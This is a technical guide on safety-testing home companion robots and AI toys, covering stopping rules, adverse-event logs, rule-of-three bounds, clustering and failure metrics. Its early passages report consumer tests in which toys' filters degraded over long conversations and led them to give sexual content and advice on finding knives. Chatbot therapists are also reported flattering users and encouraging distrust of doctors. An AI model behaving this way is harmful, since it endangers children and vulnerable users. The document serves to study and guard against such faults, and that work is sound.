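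In the test most relevant to the hazard table, a tester, again with a stated age of 8, made a series of remarks about self-harm to Bondu. Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for a parent. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals, asked follow-up questions and flagged nothing. Bondu would have passed if the test had ended after its first reply. Common Sense Media also found that supposedly real-time alerts arrived late and that parents' transcripts were missing words.

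Common Sense Media also polled parents. Among those whose children used AI toys, 4% reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% were unsure. The group argues from its 27% that the true rate is much higher than 4%, but the 27% is a share of replies in a deliberately difficult test, while the 4% is a share of families. The 33% is more useful to an evaluator, because if a third of parents do not know, an absence of complaints is poor evidence that a toy speaks safely.

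The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has tested AI toys two years in a row. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys marketed for children between 3 and 12. Some talked in depth about sexually explicit topics and gave advice on where to find matches or knives, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. OpenAI then suspended the maker of one of the toys, a teddy bear called Kumma, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

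Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the group's 2026 test of seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told the testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Kumma had improved and cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, had also failed in 2025, when the maker promised a "rigorous and detailed review". A toy therefore needs a new test even if its maker has promised a fix.

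The evidence on older people is thinner and concerns different faults. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that use large language models and related systems. In one study it covers, Swedish older adults talked with a robot running GPT-3.5, and the faults included interruptions, repetitive or incoherent replies, language errors and outdated information. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors. In another study, at a geriatric day-care unit, a robot's System Usability Scale score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 over repeated rounds of improvement that included adding a language model, and the robot failed to understand people less often.

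The safety measures Qiu and colleagues found were modest. Developers mostly instructed the model not to give medical advice, restricted it to approved sources or had it give a stock reply to unclear remarks. Few of the studies systematically reported how the robots failed or how a carer should step in when the software was unsure. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots with language models and found the research still largely exploratory. There seems to be no public test of robots for older people comparable to the toy tests, though an evaluator could use the toy testers' method.

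Most evidence on delusions comes from software without a robot body. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots that played therapists on the Character.AI platform. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals, and the testers also found excessive flattery. If a man with schizophrenia told his robot that his doctor was poisoning him, a program that flattered him and encouraged his distrust could lead him to stop his medication. It is unknown whether the robots now in homes would do this.

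Testers checking a robot's speech have to repeat each remark, because a language model can answer the same remark differently each time. If a robot gives a harmful reply to a certain remark one time in 100, testers have only a 26% chance of seeing it in 30 attempts, but a 95% chance in 300. They should also vary the wording, raise the subject late in a long conversation, and carry on after a good first reply. To test a robot for an older user, they might mention chest pain, a missed tablet, or being a burden to the family, or speak as a widow who expects her husband home for supper.

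### An emergency listener with one false alarm a month

Some robots listen for a fall or a cry for help and then call a carer. Such a robot might catch 95% of real emergencies and raise one false alarm a month. If it is in the home of a woman who has one real emergency a year, the daughter who cares for her will get an average of 0.95 real alarms and 12 false ones a year, so only about 7% of the alarms (0.95 ÷ 12.95) will be real.

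The daughter will learn this whether or not anyone tells her the figure. If she at first responds at once to nine alarms in ten, but after a year of false ones responds at once to half, the chance that a real emergency brings prompt help falls from 86% (0.95 × 0.9) to 48% (0.95 × 0.5). Raising detection from 95% to 99% would then bring that chance back up only to 50%, so cutting false alarms would do more good.

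The robot could ask "Are you all right?" and call only if it hears no reassuring answer. Suppose this cancels three-quarters of the false alarms but also 2% of the real ones, because someone on the floor says "I'm fine" out of habit. The daughter now gets three false alarms a year and 0.93 real ones, so about 24% are real. The robot now misses about 7 in 100 emergencies instead of 5. If the daughter now responds promptly 70% of the time, the chance of prompt help in an emergency is 65%, so the trade-off is worth making. It may not be worth making for someone with dementia, who may say yes to any question.

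After a false alarm, the daughter makes an unnecessary phone call or drive, and she knows at once that the alarm was false. If the robot misses an emergency, her mother may lie on the floor until the next visit, perhaps believing that help is on its way. She may also have put her pendant alarm in a drawer because she was relying on the robot, which would leave her worse off than she was before it arrived.

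A listener that has stopped working also raises no alarms, so the daughter could mistake a fault for a sign that all is well. If false alarms come at random, once a month on average, a working listener has a 37% chance of raising none in any given month. The daughter would have good reason to suspect a fault only after about three months without an alarm. The robot should send a status signal every hour, and someone should get a message when the signal stops. A monthly staged call checks the parts that the signal does not, such as the microphone and the daughter's phone number.

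People with dementia may also have trouble addressing a robot by name. Qiu and colleagues describe a comparison in dementia care where people found a robot harder to use than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet because they had to call it by a particular name. A robot that listens for emergencies should respond to a cry even if the person doesn't say its name.

### Writing the stopping rules

A team that finds a serious problem halfway through a trial has reasons to carry on. It has spent the money, the users like the robot, and an innocent explanation is usually available. If the team writes stopping rules before the trial, it decides when to stop while nobody has much at stake. The following examples would suit a talking robot that gives reminders and has an emergency function.

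| Condition | What stops | When it may restart |
|---|---|---|
| Robot gives a harmful reply to talk of self-harm | Generated conversation, on every robot | Someone outside the company has repeated the conversation, with variations, and found no harmful reply |
| User takes a wrong dose after a faulty reminder | Medicine reminders on every robot with that software; carers phone instead | The team has found the cause and tested the repair |
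| Robot misses a real emergency | Reliance on the robot; every family hears the same day | The team has found the cause and staged calls succeed |
| Mobile robot knocks someone over or traps them | Movement, on every robot of that model | The team has repeated the test in a furnished flat |
| Five missed reminders in one home in a week | Reliance on that robot's reminders, until someone has checked it | The fault is known and reminders have worked for a week |
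| User, or the person who speaks for her, wants it gone | That robot, the same day | Only if she asks for it back |

Most of these rules stop one function and leave the rest running, because switching off the whole robot can also cause harm. The user may lose her reminders and her company on the same day. A robot should have a safe reduced mode, such as scripted speech and reminders without open conversation. The team should also test that it can switch functions off, including when the robot is offline. The user also needs a working stop control. When a Common Sense Media tester pressed Miko 3's stop button during a song, the robot said to check with a grown-up and kept playing.

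A single event is enough to trigger the rules about severe harm. For common, milder faults, the threshold has to be calculated. With four reminders a day, each home has 28 a week. A rule that acts on any home below 90% in a week would act at three misses. If the R2 delivers 95% of reminders, as claimed, and the misses are independent, it has a 16% chance of missing at least three in any given week. In a twenty-home trial, about three homes a week would trip the rule even though their robots were working as claimed, and staff would soon ignore it, much as the daughter did with the alarms. Raising the threshold to five misses cuts the chance of a false trip to about 1% per home per week, and a robot that had declined to 70% would still trip the rule in about 95% of weeks. A separate, faster check, such as a phone call after two misses in a row, can catch a robot that has stopped giving reminders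 altogether.

### Recording and reviewing adverse events

An adverse event is any harm to a person during the deployment, whether or not the robot is known to have caused it. The log has to include harms with no obvious link to the robot, because the person who first hears of a fall can seldom judge what led to it. The person who fell may have tripped over a cable or got up because the robot spoke.

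Suppose people in a trial fall about once every two years, with or without a robot. A six-month trial in twenty homes would then have about five falls. A rule that stopped the trial after any fall would stop nearly every trial. The chance of no falls would be under 1%, so if a trial reported none, probably nobody asked participants about them.

Each entry should give the date of the event, the date the team learned of it, who reported it, what happened, the robot's software version and what the robot did in the hours before. The gap between the two dates is also a result, and it would have been long for the hospital stay that the RoBoHoN team discovered only after its trial. Near misses, such as a wrong reminder that the user ignored, belong in the same log under a separate heading.

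Evaluators need to search for harmful speech, because often nobody reports it. "If a toy breaks, we know it right away," Teresa Murray of PIRG says in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, contrasting this with a chatbot that talks to a child in ways the parents would not approve of. Reading exchanges at random finds little on its own. If twenty homes produce 600 exchanges a day and a reviewer reads 5% of them, the reviewer will find a harmful reply that occurs once a week only once every twenty weeks on average. Software can flag risky words, and the reviewer can read everything flagged plus a random sample of the rest to see what the software misses. Given Bondu's missing words and late alerts, the reviewer should work from the original recordings, if the user has consented, rather than the maker's summary page.

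A nurse or trial coordinator can review each event first. At least two people whom the manufacturer does not employ should then decide whether the robot contributed, one with clinical experience of these users and one who can read the robot's logs. They need the authority to stop the trial without asking the sponsor. A reasonable timetable would have someone look at a death, hospital stay, wrong dose or mention of self-harm on the day the team learns of it, including weekends, and give the reviewers three days to work out the cause and decide whether to pause. Minor events can wait for a weekly meeting. If a stopping rule has already been met, the team should switch off the function before investigating the cause.

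### People who cannot report harm

A woman with dementia may not remember a fall, a child may not know that a reply was wrong, and a man whose robot agrees with his delusion will probably think that only the robot makes sense. The log for such users therefore needs a named observer who sees the person at least weekly and did not choose the robot.

The observer checks for new bruises and changes in sleep or appetite, and notes whether the robot is plugged in and whether the user avoids it or argues with it. The observer can also count the tablets in the pillbox. If a woman takes two tablets a day and started four weeks ago with 60, four should remain. Seven left means she missed three, and two left suggests she took two extra. A dispenser that records each opening is better, because a count would not reveal a week in which she missed one tablet and doubled another. For a child, a parent can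 read the transcripts and ask what the robot has been talking about.

If a person doesn't respond to the robot for a day between visits, someone should phone them, and visit if nobody answers. Someone with dementia who has no observer should not have an unsupervised robot.

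## Choose the number of homes and months

A trial that records no serious harm does not show that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point to surgeons about a run of operations without complications. How much risk could remain depends on how much the team observed, so an evaluator can calculate it before the trial and use it to decide how many robots to install and for how long.

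### What an event-free trial shows

Let r be the rate of serious events per robot-day. If events come at random and r never changes, the chance of seeing none in T robot-days is e^(−rT). The larger r is, the smaller this chance. The evaluator looks for the rate at which it falls to 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, if a trial has no events in T robot-days, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/T, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such trials would have had at least one event.

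The DART trial put robots in four homes for six weeks, or 168 robot-days. If no serious events occur in a trial of that size, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/168 per robot-day, or 6.5 per home per year. Such a trial could not rule out a robot that causes a serious event every eight weeks on average. A robot that caused one per home per year would have a 63% chance of causing none during the trial.

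The bound is a worst case, not an estimate of the likely rate. For a best guess after zero events, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 0.4/T instead of 3/T. For 168 robot-days, 0.4/T is about 0.9 events per home per year. This estimate is useful for comparing two robots when only one has had any events, but a safety claim needs the upper bound, because the buyer wants to know how high the rate could still be.

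Showing that a robot causes fewer than one serious event per ten home-years (a home-year is one robot in one home for a year) takes 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 event-free home-years, or about 11,000 robot-days. Even that may not be enough, because in a programme the size of Daejeon's, with 1,000 robots, one event per ten home-years would mean 100 people seriously harmed every year. The R2 trial, with twenty homes for six months, would cover only ten home-years, so even if it recorded no serious events, it could not rule out 300 people seriously harmed every year in a programme of that size.

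If one event does occur, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, and the same claim needs 47 home-years. Estimating a rate takes far more data than bounding it. In *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. For a harm that happens once in ten home-years, that is 960 home-years. They also calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as American drivers, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe enough. Likewise, home trials alone cannot show that a robot's risk of causing a fatal accident is low enough.

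### When the rule of three misleads

The rule assumes that the rate is the same in every home and on every day, that the robot does not change, and that someone notices every event, and any of these assumptions can be wrong. If thirty robots run for a year and get a new language model after four months, only the last 20 home-years count towards a claim about what the current robot says, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.15 events per home per year. All 30 home-years still count for hazards the update could not affect, such as the charging cable.

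If people report only half of the serious events, the upper bound on their rate doubles. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes on American roads go unreported. A bathroom fall by someone with dementia is easier to miss than a car crash.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows whether a claim would hold even under the best conditions. If it would not, there is no need to argue about the details. The contributor also fairly objects to treating a trial as the only evidence, since makers take precautions before anyone uses a product. We can tell without 30 home-years of testing that a cloth doll cannot knock anyone over, but we cannot rule out a harmful reply from a language model in the same way.

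The rule also doesn't work for harms that happen without a robot, such as falls. For these, the evaluator needs a comparison group without robots. At the earlier rate of one fall every two years, each group would need about 47 home-years for an 80% chance of detecting that robots double the rate. Detecting a rise of one-fifth would take about 860 home-years in each group, and more if a few people have most of the falls.

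### More homes or more months

One hundred homes for 3.6 months and thirty homes for a year both come to 30 home-years. The rule of three gives them the same bound only because it assumes the risk is the same on day 300 as on day 3.

The rate of problems in a real home probably isn't constant. Batteries age and cables fray. A woman who could follow the robot's questions in March may not be able to in November. In winter she moves about more in the dark, and in summer she may go away and leave the robot unplugged. In many countries the clocks change twice a year, which could make a reminder robot speak at the wrong time. She may use the robot less as the novelty fades, or she may come to depend on it. If a battery design begins to swell after eight months, the shorter 100-home trial will end without a case, while the longer 30-home trial might have many.

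A trial in more homes is more likely to include some with an uncommon fault. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, stress how much private homes differ in floor plan, lighting and clutter. If a fault affects only 3% of homes, such as those with a certain make of router, a trial in 100 homes has a 95% chance of including at least one affected home, compared with 60% for a trial in 30 homes.

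Drug regulators faced the same choice and decided to follow many people briefly and fewer people for longer. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug rules, covers medicines for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should take the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. Most side effects first appear within a few months, so they will show up in the larger groups, but some may appear only later. By the rule of three, if none of the 100 has a serious side effect during the year, the true one-year risk is unlikely to exceed 3%.

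A robot trial could do the same by putting forty robots in homes for three months and another twenty in homes for a year, which also makes 30 home-years. The team should spread the installations across the year, because if every robot arrives in September, nobody can separate the effects of having a robot for six months from the effects of winter.

ICH asks for a drug to be tested on more people when its benefit is small or uncertain, because there is less benefit to outweigh any harm. The benefit of most companion robots would also be small or uncertain.

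### Days, hours or conversations

A robot-day is a good unit for a harm that can happen at any time, such as a battery fire. Other harms can happen only in certain situations. A robot can run into someone only while it is moving, and it can give bad advice only when someone talks to it. Quigley and colleagues define the denominator as the number of opportunities for, or exposures to, the risk.

Suppose twenty mobile robots each move for 20 minutes a day and spend 90 days in homes without a collision. Over those 600 hours of movement, the upper bound on the collision rate is one per 200 hours. That means up to about 0.6 collisions a year for someone who uses the robot as the participants did, and up to 3.7 for someone who has it fetching and patrolling two hours a day. The MoveCare robots ran for about 130 robot-weeks without a collision, which gives an upper bound of 1.2 collisions per home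 per year, but only for people who have the robot move about as much as those users did.

For speech, the unit is the exchange, and only checked exchanges count. The reviewer who reads 5% of 600 exchanges a day will have checked 2,700 after ninety days. If none was harmful, the upper bound is one harmful reply in 900 exchanges, or one a month in each home at 30 exchanges a day.

Rare events are the hardest to collect enough data on. In a year-long trial in thirty homes, only four people might mention self-harm to the robot. Even if it replied well to all four, it could still be giving a bad reply about half the time. The exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53% (the rule of three is accurate only above about thirty observations). If each of the thirty users had one real emergency and the robot caught them all, it might still miss one in ten. Staging a call in each home once a month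 would add 360 observations, and if the robot caught them all, the bound on missed staged calls would fall below 1%. But a researcher shouting for help is easier to recognise than a woman moaning behind a closed door, so the robot may miss real emergencies more often.

The evaluator should set an exposure target for each serious hazard in the table, because a trial that is long enough to test the battery can be far too short to test the emergency listener.

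### Repeated observations in one home

Twenty homes observed once a week for 26 weeks give 520 observations, but they provide less evidence than 520 independent observations would, because a home with a weak signal this week will probably have one next week. In SYMPARTNER's worst home, the robot worked only 39% of the time, and observing that home for more weeks would mostly have repeated the same result.

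The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between homes. At 0, two observations from the same home are no more alike than two from different homes, and at 1 they are identical. The number of observations in each home, m, and the ICC together give the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks the sample:

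design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 26 observations per home and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.5 = 13.5. The 520 observations therefore give about as much information as 39 independent ones (520 ÷ 13.5).

If the robots worked without a fault in 90% of those weeks, an evaluator who ignored clustering would report a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The correct margin is about 9.5 points, so the true figure could be near 80%. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a survey of patients grouped by medical practice, warns that the same mistake makes confidence intervals too narrow.

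Running the trial for a second six months would raise the effective sample from 38.5 to 39.2, while doubling the homes to forty would raise it to 77. With twenty homes, the effective sample cannot exceed 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40, however long the trial runs. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* also concludes that adding places is more efficient than examining more people in each. The later months do little to make the average more precise, but they are still worth having because they can reveal faults that take time to develop.

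An ICC of 0.5 is high compared with those in schools and universities, where most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A high value is plausible here because weekly observations in one home involve the same user, floor and router each time, whereas a seminar group is made up of different students. With an ICC of 0.1, the 520 observations would be equivalent to about 149 independent ones. The evaluator should estimate the ICC from a pilot, or plan for 0.5 if there isn't one.

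Clustering also affects the rule of three. If the danger is concentrated in a few homes, observing safe homes for more days won't reveal it. A cautious evaluator therefore repeats the calculation, counting homes instead of days. If none of thirty homes had a serious event in a year, up to about 10% of similar homes could still have one in a year. With only four homes, up to 53% could.

There is even less evidence about special groups of users. If a trial of thirty homes for a year includes only three people with dementia, they account for three event-free home-years, and the upper bound for them is one serious event per home per year. The R2's maker can't use the results from the other 27 homes to reassure the family of someone with Alzheimer's disease.

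### Dropouts and gaps in the log

People who leave a trial early are rarely a random selection. They have more reason to return a robot that keeps freezing than one that works, and even more reason to return one that frightened them. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and collected their reasons for refusing or abandoning the robots.

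Suppose twenty homes start a trial of the R2. Sixteen finish, and in those the robot speaks 95% of its reminders. Four leave after a month in which it spoke 60%. Counting only the homes that finished gives 95%, the figure the maker claimed. Counting all twenty equally gives 88%. The maker's second condition, that no home may fall below 90%, also holds among the homes that finished, because every home below 90% has left.

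The evaluator should report results for everyone who received a robot, including data collected from people before they left, and ask each person who leaves why. A person can give up the robot without leaving the study. If the team keeps phoning her until the planned end date, it will hear about a fall she has a week after sending the robot back.

Asking little of participants also helps keep them in the trial. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how to study people's use of AI over long periods, notes that requiring people to take part at scheduled times drives dropout. A robot can record its own running without any effort from participants, whereas a weekly questionnaire may lead the most tired or unwell to drop out. If one home in five is likely to leave, on average halfway through, a team that wants 30 home-years from a one-year trial should start with 34 homes. The extra homes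 make up for the lost days, but not for the missing information about why people left.

Missing logs cause a similar error, because a fault that stops the robot working, such as a flat battery, often stops the log as well. In the R2 trial, 14,400 reminders are due. Suppose logs are missing for 1,440 of them, and the robot gave 12,442 of the other 12,960 on time, which is 96%. If it also gave all the unlogged reminders on time, the true figure is 96.4% and the claim of 95% holds. If it gave none of them, the figure is 86.4% and the claim fails. The evaluator should publish both figures and, unless there is other evidence, judge the claim on the lower one.

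The robot can store its log in its own memory and send it when the network returns. This recovers the record of a network outage, but not of time when the battery was dead. For dead batteries, a cheap meter on the charging socket would show when the robot last had power. For serious harm, a day with no log still counts as observed if somebody phoned the user soon afterwards and asked what had happened. If nobody did, the evaluator should leave that day out of T.

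### How large the published studies are

Most studies are much smaller and shorter than these calculations require. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent count of humanoid robot studies, found 59. Of these, 58% had 25 or fewer participants. Of the 55 that gave a length, 30 lasted a week or less and only four lasted more than 24 weeks. Only six took place in homes, compared with fifteen in long-term care facilities, where staff can reposition or reset a stuck robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that private households have no such staff and often wait a long time between visits, so robot-days in a care facility are poor evidence about a private home.

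Reviews of other kinds of robot found much the same, although they overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness* (Mahmoudi Asl, Molinari Ulate and colleagues, 2022) covered 33 studies with 5 to 139 participants. Eight of these studies put robots in private homes, for between five days and three months. The 26 dementia studies in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) had 558 participants in total, an average of 21 per study, and most lasted 4 to 12 weeks. Four of the 26 did not say whether a facilitator was present, so readers cannot tell whether any of their robot-days were unsupervised. In *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a survey of robots for well-being, 72% of the studies had only one session.

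A few studies ran for longer or included more homes. In *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, RoBoHoN stayed with five women for a year and a half, with only light and occasional support. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received a care robot. The table shows what studies of five sizes could establish if every robot stayed in its home throughout and nobody was seriously harmed. These figures are calculated from the size of each study, not from its safety results.

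| Study | Exposure | Most serious events per home per year that zero events would allow | Share of homes that could still have an event in a stay this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, 10 homes for a week (Antony and colleagues) | 70 robot-days | 15.6 | 26% |
| DART, 4 homes for 6 weeks (Kian and colleagues) | 168 robot-days | 6.5 | 53% |
| Care robot, 30 people for 2 months | 5 home-years | 0.6 | 10% |
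| RoBoHoN, 5 homes for 18 months | 7.5 home-years | 0.4 | 45% |
| Robots in 70 homes for 6 months (De Graaf and colleagues) | 35 home-years | 0.09 | 4% |

Only the study by De Graaf and colleagues exceeds 30 home-years, and that total is nominal because some participants refused or abandoned their robots. The RoBoHoN series gives a smaller bound per year than the two-month study but a much larger bound on the share of homes, because five women are too few to represent many others.

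Studies of these sizes can support claims about common problems. Four homes over six weeks were enough to show that DART had technical faults, and a study of twenty homes has an 88% chance of including at least one home with a fault that affects one home in ten. Such studies can also show that people understand the instructions, or that the robot works most of the time. With the clustering in the earlier example, twenty homes would be too few to reliably distinguish a robot that works in 95% of weeks from one that works in 90%. None of these studies could show that serious harm happens less than once in a hundred home-years, which would take 300 home-years without serious harm.

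Large programmes already run for long enough. Hyodol's dolls in South Korea together accumulate 30 home-years in about 18 hours. But a day in a home counts towards the bound only if someone would have heard about a serious event that day, which is doubtful where nobody tracks whether people use the robots.

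## Record, count and explain failures

Two teams can observe the same robot in the same home for a month and report different failure rates, because one includes the night the robot woke its owner and the other counts only crashes. So an evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure before the trial starts, and record enough detail to find out why each failure happened.

### Failures for the user and failures of the machine

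For the user, a failure is any time the robot does not do what they were told to expect, or does something they have to put up with or fix. A technical failure is any part working outside its specification, such as a motor that does not respond or a program that crashes.

Many events are failures only in the user's experience or only in the robot's technical operation. In the MoveCare trials, wheeled Giraff-X robots tested older people's memory with questions such as what the person next to them on the bus had been wearing. The robots worked as designed, but users rang the technicians to report that the robot "had gone insane", and the team dropped the questions. The trials also had technical failures that users could miss. A Giraff-X corrected its position estimate whenever it reached its charger, so it could be lost for a few minutes without anyone noticing.

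An equipment fault can also look like a lapse by the user. *Seeking At-Home Long-Term Autonomy of Assistive Mobile Robots* (Luperto, Monroy and colleagues, 2022) describes a MoveCare participant who recorded only six weights in 12 weeks, although the robot gave 26 reminders. The smart scale was faulty, but the log made it look as if the participant had ignored the robot. The team learned of the fault only because the participant complained. In another home, a software update cut the scale's connection, and the robot asked for a weight every day until that user complained too. All of these reminders would have counted as successes in a tally of reminders delivered.

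Each incident should have one log entry, with separate columns for what the user experienced and what the machine did. Evaluators should use the user's column to judge whether the claim holds, and engineers can use the machine's column to help find the cause.

The team also has to decide in advance how to count borderline cases. If the robot reaches its charger on the third try, that is one completed task and two failed attempts. If the user tells the robot to come back later, as MoveCare users did in about a tenth of conversations, the task has neither failed nor been completed, so it needs its own category.

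### The measures

Four measures cover most of what a buyer needs to know:

- Task success = tasks completed correctly ÷ tasks due
- Availability = time the robot was able to work ÷ time it should have been able to work
- Mean time between rescues = time the robot was working ÷ number of rescues
- Mean time to recovery = total time out of action ÷ number of breakdowns

Suppose that in one home of the 180-day R2 trial, the reminder robot freezes six times. The user restarts it within an hour three times, but the other three freezes last two, three and seven days, until her daughter visits. The robot is out of action for just over 12 days in total, so its availability is 93%. It works for about 28 days on average between freezes, and the mean time to recovery is two days. The evaluator should also report the longest gap, because the mean doesn't show that the user went a week without reminders.

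Of the 720 reminders due, the robot missed 48 because of those 12 days. If it also misses ten while running, it gives 662 reminders, which is 98.5% of the 672 due while it was running but only 92% of all 720. The R2's maker claimed 95%, so whether the robot meets that claim in this home depends on which total the evaluator divides by.

Rescues need an equally strict definition. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) measured the "total system lifetime" of mobile robots in an office building and a care facility. The clock restarted after a failure the robot could not recover from, or when an expert had to step in unasked. Their longest run was 28 days. In the two 2015 deployments, which ran for about 62 days in total, robots also bumped into things and had to ask people nearby to push them clear, and 177 of these recoveries succeeded. The pushes did not restart the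 clock, because anyone on site could give them. If every push had counted as a rescue, the robots would have needed one about every eight and a half hours. Leaving the pushes out is reasonable in a building full of staff, but not in the home of a woman who lives alone and uses a walking frame.

*Sobi* (2021), a trial of a patrolling service robot outside the home, separately reports nine remote log-ins, four interventions by supervisors, and 27 successful dockings out of 28. A reader who saw only the four interventions would underestimate how much help the robot needed.

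A robot that does nothing rarely breaks down, so Hawes and colleagues also reported the share of permitted time that the robots spent on tasks, which was just over half in 2015. This measure works less well in a home, where a good robot may have only a few things to do each day. Reporting failures as a share of the tasks due also reveals inactivity, because a robot that stays on its charger all day misses those tasks.

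The evaluator must also decide when a recovery is complete. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful only if no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. By that rule, the robots freed themselves from carpets in 16 of 263 attempts. For a reminder robot, a sensible rule is to count recovery as complete when the robot next gives a reminder correctly.

### What to log

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend logging docking misses, network drops, clock drift and the time each recovery takes. The table adds other events and the details that make a record of each useful.

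| Event | What to record | What a simple count would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Missed docking | Every attempt, the battery level, who or what got the robot back | Repeated tries before a success |
| Lost network | Start, end and the tasks due in between | Whether reminders still sounded offline |
| Speech fallback | Repeated questions, stock replies, switches to buttons, time taken to answer | Conversations that succeed slowly |
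| Lost position | Place, time and how the robot recovered | One bad room causing most of the trouble |
| Restart | Cause, and whether the software, the user or a technician did it | A program that crashes and restarts all night |
| Rescue | Who did it, how they found out, minutes spent | Work done by the family |
| Change of software or settings | Date, version and who made it | Faults that began with an update |

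Response time matters because users notice delays. Once a Giraff-X robot had found its user and started talking, the conversation succeeded 98% of the time. But when users rated the statement that they noticed no delays between the robot's requests and its answers, the median was 2 on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. Slow connections caused many of the pauses, which a count of failed conversations would have missed.

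Where or when a robot fails can point to the cause. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes five families' frustration with a robot that failed to find its way around. The problems included carpets, blocked hallways and a charging dock that someone had moved. If a robot docks reliably until one afternoon and then keeps missing the dock, someone has probably moved it.

Comparing logs from two devices can also reveal a fault that neither log shows alone. In the DART system, every command from the web page to the robot had an identifier and a time, and the robot sent back a message when it finished or hit an error. An evaluator can match the commands to these messages, and any command with no matching message shows when something went wrong.

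According to Antony and colleagues, researchers can seldom maintain home robots remotely, so faults require visits. With a log, the technician at least knows which spare part to bring. But the log can also show when someone slept, went out or had visitors, so the team has to weigh its usefulness against the loss of privacy.

### The "still alive" signal

A robot with a flat battery cannot send an error message, but a server can raise an alert when the robot's regular status signal fails to arrive. The hourly signal that an emergency listener needs is therefore useful for any other robot too. The MoveCare team added such a "keepalive" message after unstable connections had caused trouble. It also programmed its robot to send a "last wish" message when it was stranded and running out of power. That message can explain why a robot is about to go silent, but a robot cannot send one if somebody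 unplugs it or the router fails.

The team has to choose how many signals may go missing before anyone acts. Suppose a robot sends one an hour and 2% get lost on the way for no important reason. If the server raises an alert after a single missing signal, a programme with 1,000 robots will have 480 false alerts a day. If it waits for three in a row, there will be about one every five days, and a dead robot will come to light within two to three hours. (Real losses come in clusters, because a router may be off all evening, so the true number of false alerts would be higher.)

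The robot's status signal should come from the program that does the work, because a separate program can keep sending it for weeks after the reminder program has frozen. Each signal should include the battery level, the robot's clock time and the last task completed. Detecting a loudspeaker that has failed or been turned down requires another check, such as playing a short tone and testing whether the robot's own microphone picks it up.

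The last signal also helps date the failure. If a daughter finds the robot not working on Friday and there is no signal, it may have stopped on Thursday night or the previous Saturday. An evaluator who does not know when it stopped should assume the earliest possible time.

### MoveCare from the laboratory to a flat

Most of these problems occurred in the MoveCare field study, which Luperto reports in unusual detail. A Giraff-X robot waits on its charger until the system gives it a task, then looks for the user, drives up and speaks. It can give a reminder, ask a short question or ask the person to step on a smart scale. The system uses motion sensors to estimate which room the person is in and microphones around the home to detect calls for help.

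In the laboratory, the robots navigated, docked and recognised speech with success rates well above 90%. Luperto and colleagues also had a Giraff-X, guided by motion sensors, look for a person in a mock-up of a four-room flat. It succeeded in all 20 runs, although 15 of them used a dummy on a chair. In the later home trial, where real people walked off and some rooms were off limits to the robot, 76% of searches succeeded.

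The team then tested a robot for nine days in a furnished flat of about 65 square metres in Milan, where one person was living. They gave the robot 116 tasks, about as many as it would normally get in a month. Three failed and needed someone to recover the robot by hand, so 97% succeeded. The robot also failed to dock 22 times, because it had driven up close to the person on the sofa or at the table and could not easily get out again. Passages narrower than 70 centimetres slowed it down. The team had seen this in the laboratory but had underestimated how common it would be. They made the robot retry failed dockings and drive more carefully near narrow gaps. Seven residents of a Spanish care facility then tried the system, and the team adjusted the robot's speed in response to their comments.

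Squeezing a month of tasks into nine days is a quick way to find faults in the tasks, but it exposes the robot to only nine days and nights of power cuts, visitors and half-closed doors. This mattered because the robots in the home trial were idle 98% of the time, and most of the critical problems users reported came from unexpected events during that idle time.

### 132 robot-weeks in ten homes

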